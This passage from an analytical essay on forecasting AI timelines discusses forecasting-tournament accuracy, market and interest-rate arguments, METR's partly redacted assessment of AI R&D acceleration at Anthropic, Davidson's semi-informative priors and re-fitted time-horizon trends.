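The researchers' record on short-range forecasts is mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 specific milestones in the 2016 survey about six years later and judged the overall forecast roughly right. The forecasts in the 2022 survey were less accurate. Researchers expected AI to need years before it could write a good high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months.

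Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran forecasting contests on AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated progress at first. By the second year the AI experts had improved, while the superforecasters still underestimated it.

A larger tournament in 2022 produced a similar result. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects including AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what AI went on to do:

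| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results largely reflect one fact, that language models improved faster than expected. Counting them as a single typical result gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 in the experts' favour, whereas four independent results would give about 65.

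Over all 38 settled questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 by a factor of at least 30. On average, individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple program that extended the current trend.

In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts on more recent questions, including many from LEAP. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. He doesn't give a figure for every group's median, but his own forecasts for the first two tests below were more optimistic than most people's.

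| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
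| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Some people did anticipate the FrontierMath scores. Epoch AI scored forecasts for 2025 that 421 people, most of them with fairly little experience in AI, had made around the start of that year. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the year-end FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Yet even this unusually optimistic group underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, forecasting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

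AI may now forecast as well as superforecasters. In early 2026, a LEAP survey asked when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a response to the organisers' summary of the results, argues for combining superforecasters with AI instead of choosing between them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI had probably matched superforecasters by July, although many of the margins of error overlap and the results may shift as more questions are settled.

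The forecasts for the wider economy were much more accurate than those for AI itself. An earlier analysis of a Metaculus tournament, on the website of the funder Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters underestimated test scores but somewhat overestimated economic measures. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the writer Richard Hanania draws a distinction that fits this record. He accepts that people in the industry were right that AI would improve very fast, but says this doesn't show they are right that it will transform the world.

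A good record of forecasting AI test results may not carry over to forecasting how AI performs in real work inside AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the length of tasks AI could handle in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would suggest. Everyday work is messier than a test that a computer can mark. Forecasters who predicted too slow a rise in METR's time horizons could therefore still be right about how soon AI can replace researchers.

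### From short range to long range

So far there is little evidence that the people who forecast the next two years best can also be trusted about the next thirty. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. Epoch AI likewise found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate in their forecasts for 2025.

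People who agree on next year's test scores can still disagree about whether high scores lead to AGI. A good forecasting record shows that someone understands how fast AI is improving, so it should count for more on questions that depend mostly on speed, such as the length of tasks AI will complete next year, than on whether some essential ability is missing.

A track record also changes a pooled forecast less than one might expect. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and the experts gave 9%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 5%. Using the likelihood ratio of 2.8 from their AI forecasts gives the experts 74% of the weight and raises the pooled forecast to about 7%. Even the full ratio of 65 would raise it only to just under 9%. A weighted average can't exceed the highest forecast in the pool, and both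 groups made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out. A forecaster in late 2026 should learn more from events since then than from working out which group to believe.

People's latest forecasts are more useful for the same reason. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that by June 2026, both the experts and the superforecasters on its LEAP panel had raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact from nine months earlier.

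### Prices as pooled opinion

A market price combines the opinions of many people who lose money when they are wrong, so they have less incentive to exaggerate or to sound sober. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, observes that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry.

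The best-known argument from prices is about interest rates. In early 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that investors did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years. They started from a standard formula, which in simplified form is:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + (θ × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction

The real rate is the interest rate after inflation. Impatience is how much people prefer having money now to having it later, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them rich or kill them soon, so either expectation should raise interest rates.

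Suppose impatience is 1%, θ is 1 and people expect growth of 2%. The real rate is then about 3%. If investors thought there was a 20% chance that AI would make the economy grow by 30% next year, expected growth would be 7.6% and the rate on a one-year loan should rise to about 8.6%. If they instead saw a 5% risk of extinction within the year and still expected 2% growth, the rate would rise to about 8%. In early 2023, however, inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds paid less than 2%.

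Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either AGI was not near or the market was badly wrong. In the second case, anyone who recognized the mistake could make money by betting that bond prices would fall. They could profit before AGI arrived, because prices would fall as soon as other investors started to agree with them.

Critics answer that other investors might not agree until it was too late. Someone who bet against bonds in 2023 and had to wait ten years would pay to hold the position all that time, and few professional investors can keep a bet that looks wrong for so long. If AI then killed everyone, the winnings would be worthless. A few well-informed people also can't move a market as large as US government debt. On this view, bond prices mostly reflect the opinions of investors who haven't thought much about AGI.

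Another objection is that rates might not rise even if investors expected AGI. People who think AI will take their jobs may save more, because investments would be their only income, and that would push rates down. The formula also assumes that bond buyers will share in the growth. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around major model releases, which makes this objection harder to dismiss, though their results concern changes over a short period. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish relied on the level of rates, which could be too low to fit a widespread belief in AGI for reasons unrelated to the slight falls after each release.

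The size of the update depends on which side is right about how markets work, and interest rates alone can't settle that. Suppose you give a 20% chance to AGI within some period and then learn that long-term rates are low. If you think markets are efficient and would produce rates this low 10% of the time when AGI is near and 80% of the time when it is far, your estimate should fall to 3%. If the critics persuade you and you put those figures at 50% and 70%, it should fall only to 15%.

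Prices have a much better record on questions that are settled soon. On part of ForecastBench, forecasters see a prediction market's current price before giving their own probability. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, looked at all 527 human and AI forecasters that had taken the test by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough settled questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price they had seen, and none reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested. A program that only repeated the price would therefore have outscored most of them, but someone who already knew the price would learn nothing from it.

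## Evidence that only insiders have seen

Only Anthropic and a few visitors had seen the data behind the findings that moved AI timelines most in 2026, so surveys and market prices did not reflect those findings. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly with the help of AI. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Everyone else had to decide how much to trust a conclusion they could not check.

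### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and they held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Passages quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* list other evidence they saw, including test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, internal surveys, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

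The main measurement is a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index. METR's overall judgement was that the speed-up was about twofold on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised by 1.3-fold or 3-fold.

The result depends a lot on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR's two explanations for the 1.4 are that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models. The first could matter a lot. For example, if the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points in the year after, the ratio is 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13.5 points a year, the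 same 19-point rise gives a ratio of only 1.4.

Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's number is higher because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that there were three of these, the last of which finished training in September or October.

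METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's speed-up. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its old level, the increase was 0.9 times the old pace. 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

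METR also gave reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in messier work, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw nothing likely to hold progress back over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

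These findings are about how near powerful AI is. On danger, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low.

### Updating on a conclusion without its evidence

An outsider who hasn't seen the data can still update on the fact that METR saw it and came to this conclusion. The likelihood ratio depends on how often METR would reach the same conclusion if it were false.

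Suppose a reader gives a 25% chance that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, and thinks METR would report a doubling 70% of the time if there had been one and 10% of the time if there hadn't. If METR reports a doubling, the likelihood ratio is 7, so the reader's odds go from 1:3 to 7:3 and the probability rises to 70%. Someone at Anthropic might be nearly certain, having seen hidden data that is a thousand times as likely if the pace had doubled as if it hadn't. But the reader's ratio can't exceed 10, even if METR always detects a real doubling, because the reader thinks METR would also report one 10% of the time when the pace hadn't doubled.

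A reader who instead puts METR's error rate at 30% should raise their probability only from 25% to 44%. Most of the argument about the report is over this error rate.

There are several reasons to put the chance that METR was biased fairly low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. METR had also publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning earlier in the year, and it had not expected to find a clear acceleration. It thought one would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power, so other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably fast to produce one, according to a German passage in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.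 Since METR changed its mind against its own expectations, it is less likely to have seen what it wanted to see.

On the other hand, METR measured Anthropic's progress with Anthropic's own index and relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers to help interpret the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Most of the METR team, but not all, supported the figure of about two.

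Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a longer explanation, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what caused the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

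Anthropic's secrecy about its research data is weak additional evidence of acceleration. A company with no valuable methods would have nothing to hide, but Anthropic would probably guard its data just as closely if the speed-up were 1.3x.

Redaction can also make a true report misleading. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. A forecaster who had read only the public version could reasonably have assumed a factor of 1.4.

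In November, METR could at least prevent this kind of misunderstanding about its main conclusions, because Anthropic could not change them and METR was free to say where they depended on evidence it couldn't show.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

Some of the unredacted evidence came from Anthropic's staff. Those using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff had given them quickly in informal Slack polls, and because a company speeds up by less than each person in it does.

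METR had learned from its own experiment to distrust such answers. In early 2025 it asked 16 experienced programmers to work on software projects they knew well, and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers estimated afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, that means they took 119 minutes and thought they had taken 80, overestimating their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

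AI tools have improved a lot since then, and METR's February 2026 update describes an attempt to repeat the experiment. It began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers now seemed to take about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. But many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some didn't take part and others didn't submit the tasks where they expected AI to help most. The experiment probably missed the largest gains as a result. It was also hard to measure how long a task took when a programmer had several AI agents working at once.

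By 2026 the better method was failing, partly because the tools had become so useful, and METR went back to surveys. Its May 2026 survey asked separately how much faster AI made respondents and how much more value they produced. The two can differ, since a person may finish a task in a tenth of the time when the task was hardly worth doing. METR still called surveys a flawed complement to other evidence, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

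Anthropic relied on a survey of its own staff in its February 2026 risk report. METR's May 2026 review found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing of the questions could have influenced the answers. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration well before AI could fully replace its researchers.

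That last criticism shows that unreliable surveys are a poor reason for either reassurance or alarm. In November 2025, heavy users at Anthropic reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. One participant in a discussion started by the LessWrong user wunan didn't believe this, citing METR's trial. But if people's answers are mostly noise, they can't rule out a large speed-up either.

Counting code avoids relying on opinion, but it can exaggerate gains in productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as a few years before, and says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the increase still implies researchers' output had more than doubled, on every economic model he tried. He had to assume that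 a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

The assumption matters because AI may write wordier code. Suppose coding has a weight of one half in research, so that eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If half of that code is padding, useful code rises only fourfold and output doubles. If three quarters is padding, output rises by a factor of about 1.4.

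### A forecast made in advance

Six months before METR reported a large speed-up, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had written down how he would react to one. In April 2026, Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview mentioned a fourfold productivity gain without defining it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a precise definition, which it calls "serial labor acceleration". AI provides a fourfold acceleration if the company would be equally happy without AI but with technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including thinking and sitting in meetings.

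Greenblatt thought the real figure was about 1.55. If he came to believe it was 4, his median for the Automated Coder would fall from 4 years away to about 1.3, and his median for AI matching people at all AI research from 5 years to about 2.5. Nearly all of this update would come from learning that AI was already closer to these milestones than he had realised, and very little from expecting faster progress from then on.

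People who say AI makes them four times as productive may mean only that this week's work would have taken four times as long by hand. By that measure, a researcher who used to draw one graph and now asks AI for a dozen could truthfully claim to be twelve times as productive, even if the other eleven graphs were barely worth having. Or they may mean that AI is like having four times as many colleagues. That is worth less than everyone working four times as fast, because colleagues have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others.

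Greenblatt converts labour into progress in two steps. Research needs both labour and computing power for experiments, and he combines them like this:

research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, the second factor is 1. A fourfold labour speed-up then makes research go 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. But he attributes only two thirds of AI progress to research and the other third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect:

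speed-up in AI progress = 2/3 × research speed-up + 1/3

That gives about 1.75. He is unsure of the exponent and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. The table applies all three exponents to his own April estimate and to what Anthropic's staff have reported over time.

| Labour speed-up | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's estimate, April 2026) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
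| 2 (staff median, November 2025) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 6 (Mythos 5, mid-2026) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 12 (best internal model, October 2026) | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

With Greenblatt's preferred exponent, a true twelvefold labour speed-up would make AI progress about 2.9 times as fast. METR measured progress at 1.9 times as fast, and AI's share of the increase accounts for only about 1.7 times. That implies a true labour speed-up of a little under 4 times, so the staff were overestimating by a factor of about three. An error like the one in METR's trial would explain about a third of that overestimate on a logarithmic scale, and low-value work could explain the rest.

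The comparison can't prove that the staff were wrong. If research depends mostly on computing power, so that the exponent is 0.3, the same progress would require a labour speed-up of between 11 and 12, and their answers would be almost exactly right. If the exponent is 0.7, the true speed-up would be about 2.8.

On Greenblatt's best guesses, then, METR's findings come close to meeting his condition. According to Zvi, he had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The 1.3 years in his forecast should be counted from when the speed-up reached 4, which is October at the earliest on these figures, so the median for an Automated Coder would fall in early 2028. The lower estimate of 1.4, which includes all developers, implies a labour speed-up of only about 2. That is above the 1.55 that Greenblatt estimated in April, but far below what would have changed his mind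 so drastically.

In his post, Greenblatt also questions Anthropic's claim in April that doubling the pace of progress would need about ten times the uplift the company was observing. He thought a true labour speed-up of about 5x would be enough, and he put the AI Futures Project's estimate at about 8x. Anthropic's claim now looks wrong, because six months later progress had roughly doubled although the uplift that staff reported had only tripled.

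### Was it news?

Many people shortened their timelines sharply after 5 November. Zvi, who thought they should have done so months before, made only a minor update. He points out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its document on Claude Opus 5.5.

Both reactions can be reasonable, because the readers started with different probabilities. The reader at 25% in the earlier example went to 70%. Someone who had believed Anthropic's figures and was already at 60% would reach 91% with the same ratio of 7. But that person should use a smaller ratio, because METR's measurement relies on the same index as Anthropic's and is partly the same evidence. With a ratio of 3, they would reach 82%. People who trusted METR but had dismissed the company's claims as advertising learned the most from the report.

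Outsiders had some reason to dismiss this evidence. When Anthropic published its figures on code in June, Tom's Hardware noted that they were unaudited and came days after the company had filed to go public. METR's report appeared in the month Anthropic planned to sell its shares, and investors like to hear that a company is pulling ahead. Anthropic had also invited METR in. A company that expected an evaluator to find no acceleration might not have invited one, and outsiders would then mostly hear about the companies that were speeding up.

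But the share sale doesn't explain METR's finding very well. METR had no shares to sell, and Anthropic's public report in August had erred on the low side. Anthropic also had reasons not to report a doubling, which brought it to a safety threshold it had set itself and invited questions about why it was going faster while its chief executive was asking everyone to slow down.

A more serious objection is that the measurement is weak. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration might exist only for tasks that a program or a language model can grade. If so, Anthropic could be improving twice as fast at what is easiest to train for, but little faster at choosing research directions. Such an acceleration would affect the date of an Automated Coder more than that of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which needs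 research taste.

Outsiders can look for the acceleration in data that the company doesn't control, but these are also hard to interpret. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Todd explains, however, that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and that Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total, which raises the combined growth rate even if neither company speeds up. At these rates, the two together grow about 4.8-fold if Anthropic has a fifth of the revenue and almost 6.8-fold if it has half.

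### What would make the testimony stronger

METR's later arrangement with Anthropic should help. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October the company gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems much like that of its own risk assessors. They can publish without approval. Anthropic could redact anything not already public from the November report, but under the new terms it can request redactions only in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. McCandlish describes the two projects as separate, so the November report doesn't show how the new terms will work.

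People given more access may still miss what matters. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a leading AI company because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He points out that large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have teams of resident examiners.

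Reports based on inside evidence don't always need heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR could state that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions other than what the report pointed out. But that report was about whether AI agents might escape their developers' control. Companies will probably always be more secretive about methods that make research faster, because those are worth more to a competitor.

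If Anthropic won't make the evidence public, it could show it to a second group with no ties to METR. Suppose each group would wrongly report a doubling 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would do so only 1% of the time, and the maximum likelihood ratio would rise from 10 for one group's report to 100 for two that agree. The actual gain would be smaller because both groups would study data from the same company. Zvi supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let people Anthropic hadn't chosen read METR's full report, which is about 100 pages long.

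Anthropic could also partly solve the problem by agreeing now to release the redacted passages on a fixed date. A method that would help a rival in November 2026 may be common knowledge in the industry a year later. METR would also know that others were going to check its reading of the passages.

For staff surveys, Greenblatt asks for details that a company could easily publish, including the exact question and how long people spent on it. He would also like estimates of the labour speed-up from senior people such as Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic co-founder. He cares less about a representative sample than about hearing from employees who understand the different meanings of "uplift" and have thought about forecasting, and he would prefer that an outside group asked them. He would shorten his timelines if uplift were much higher than he thought, and he guesses that some people at Anthropic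 would lengthen theirs if it were much lower.

METR could also make predictions that outsiders can check. It has seen Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's performance, and it could publish a range for that model's index score before the release without explaining where the range came from. If the index used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 19, a model released six months later should score about 9.5 points higher, instead of 5. One result would prove little, because scores are noisy and a company can choose when to release a model. Several correct predictions in a row would give readers a reason to trust METR's reading of the evidence they can't see.

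## Methods for revising a timeline as evidence arrives

After forecasters decide how much to trust a piece of evidence, such as METR's report, they have to turn it into new dates. Some use a formula that needs little more than the number of years without AGI. Others re-fit a trend, choose in advance the questions whose answers would change their minds, or simulate AI research many times and discard the simulations that don't match the new evidence. The same evidence can lead to quite different dates depending on the method.

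### Counting the years without AGI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) worked out what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they had been isolated since AI research began at Dartmouth in 1956. Their only news is a yearly message that lists how many researchers and how much computing power the field is using, and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

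Davidson treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of producing AGI. He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success after N failures in a row at 1 in N + 2. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of AGI was 1 in 66 for 2021 and 20% by the end of 2036. But Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that by the same rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% in the first ten.

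Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance for the first year. His examples and Epoch AI's fit this formula:

chance of AGI next year = 1 ÷ (X + n ÷ v)

Here 1/X is the chance of AGI in the first year, n is the number of years without AGI so far, and v (the number of "virtual successes") sets how firmly the forecaster holds to the starting estimate. Someone who starts at 1 in 100 and sees 100 years pass without AGI should drop to 1 in 200 if v is 1, but only to 1 in 110 if v is 10. Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2 and v is 1.

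Davidson's central choice is an X of 300 and a v of 1. He chose X by looking at comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. When v is 1, the yearly chances combine into a simple expression:

chance of AGI in the next m years = m ÷ (X + n + m − 1)

For the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, that is 16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%.

Now suppose 2026 ends without AGI. On this method, six more years without it are very weak evidence. The number of failures rises from 64 to 70, and the chance of AGI in the following year falls from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. The chance within the next 16 years falls from 4.22% to 4.16%. The chance by 2036 falls further, to 2.6%, but almost entirely because only ten years are left.

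The first 64 years of failure provide only weak evidence for choosing between an X of 100 and an X of 1,000. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 had given the two values equal weight. The chance of 64 straight failures is 61% if X is 100 and 94% if X is 1,000, so the weights should have moved only from 50–50 to 39–61. Laplace's starting point fits the record much worse, because it gives 64 failures a chance of 1 in 65. The failures can rule out extreme optimism, but the choice between 100 and 1,000 still depends mostly on the forecaster's judgment, and choosing 1,000 instead of 100 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9% to 1.5%.

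Instead of a year, a trial can be a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have worked on AI, or in the computing power used to develop the largest system. Davidson's central estimate of 4% by 2036 rises to 8% with the first definition and 15% with the second, because he expected both inputs to grow quickly, producing many trials within a few years. Averaging the three versions, and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

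The main objection is that the hermit never learns what AI can do. Epoch AI noted that this probably made the near-term forecasts too high in 2022, when AI was clearly much less capable than AGI. By late 2026 it makes them much too low. The hermit would know that companies were using more computing power but would not have heard about ChatGPT or the Riemann proof. Someone counting only years would have become slightly more sceptical since 2021.

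Davidson intended his result as a starting point, to be updated on other evidence. If a forecaster started in 2021 with his 8% probability of AGI by 2036, and thinks that everything since then is 12 times as likely if AGI comes by 2036 as if it doesn't, their probability should now be just above 50%. The factor of 12 has to come from outside the formula, but the formula is useful for checking the claim that AGI must be far away because it has taken so long already. On Davidson's numbers, anyone whose probability was much below 5% in 2021 had to be relying mostly on an assumption, made before any research was done, that AGI would take centuries.

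### Re-fitting a trend

Forecasters who want to use visible progress usually start with METR's time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates them. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to how long a task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. It plots these lengths on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

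METR's first estimate, published in March 2025, was a doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated it with a larger set of tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The drop from about seven months to about four is, more precisely, a drop from 196 days to 131. Roughly half of it comes from leaving out models released before 2023, and the rest comes from the new tasks.

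Changing the tasks used to measure AI progress can make past progress appear faster. METR increased its number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new set, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising those for recent ones makes the trend line steeper.

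Comparing the models at the two ends of the period shows the effect. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 986 days later. On the old tasks, the horizon rose from 5.4 to 289 minutes, which is 5.7 doublings, or one every 172 days. On the new tasks, it rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, or one doubling every 151 days. METR thinks the new set is better, but that its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

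These differences grow when people extrapolate. A working month of about 160 hours is 30 times as long as Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, so a model would need 4.9 more doublings to reach it. Counting from November 2025, a model would reach it in July 2028 if each doubling takes 196 days, in August 2027 at 131 days and in February 2027 at 89 days. The choice of which past models to include therefore moves the date by 17 months.

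A few new models can matter just as much. Suppose six models, released six months apart, have horizons that double exactly every six months, and a milestone is ten doublings beyond the horizon expected of the seventh. The seventh model then has twice the expected horizon. A line fitted to all seven has a doubling time of 5.4 months and moves the milestone about eight months closer. A line fitted to only the last three has a doubling time of four months and moves the milestone almost two years closer.

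One result like that could easily be noise. METR's range for Opus 4.5 on the new tasks is 170 to 729 minutes, so a model measured at twice the trend may not be above it. Ryan Greenblatt applied this reasoning in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were well above what he had expected, but he updated only slightly, since some models are bound to be large jumps. He updated more when Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again soon afterwards. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, as long as the results were easy to check.

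The straight line also assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

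This could explain part of the apparent acceleration since 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of only about six minutes on the new tasks, so later models had to cross the easy stretch, which would have made progress look faster than it was. But it can't explain all of the acceleration, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that stretch in February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That is still a doubling about every 113 days, although the estimate rests on only two noisy measurements.

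METR found that, for models up to March 2025, an exponential fit the data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, is hard to test because its early part looks like an exponential. METR had seen no sign of slowing, so small differences in the data would have moved the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

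By 2026 models were also becoming too capable for the tasks to measure well. In May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the new set and estimated the rest. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A forecaster who needs to know when AI can do a year's work therefore has to extrapolate the trend well beyond the last reliable measurement.

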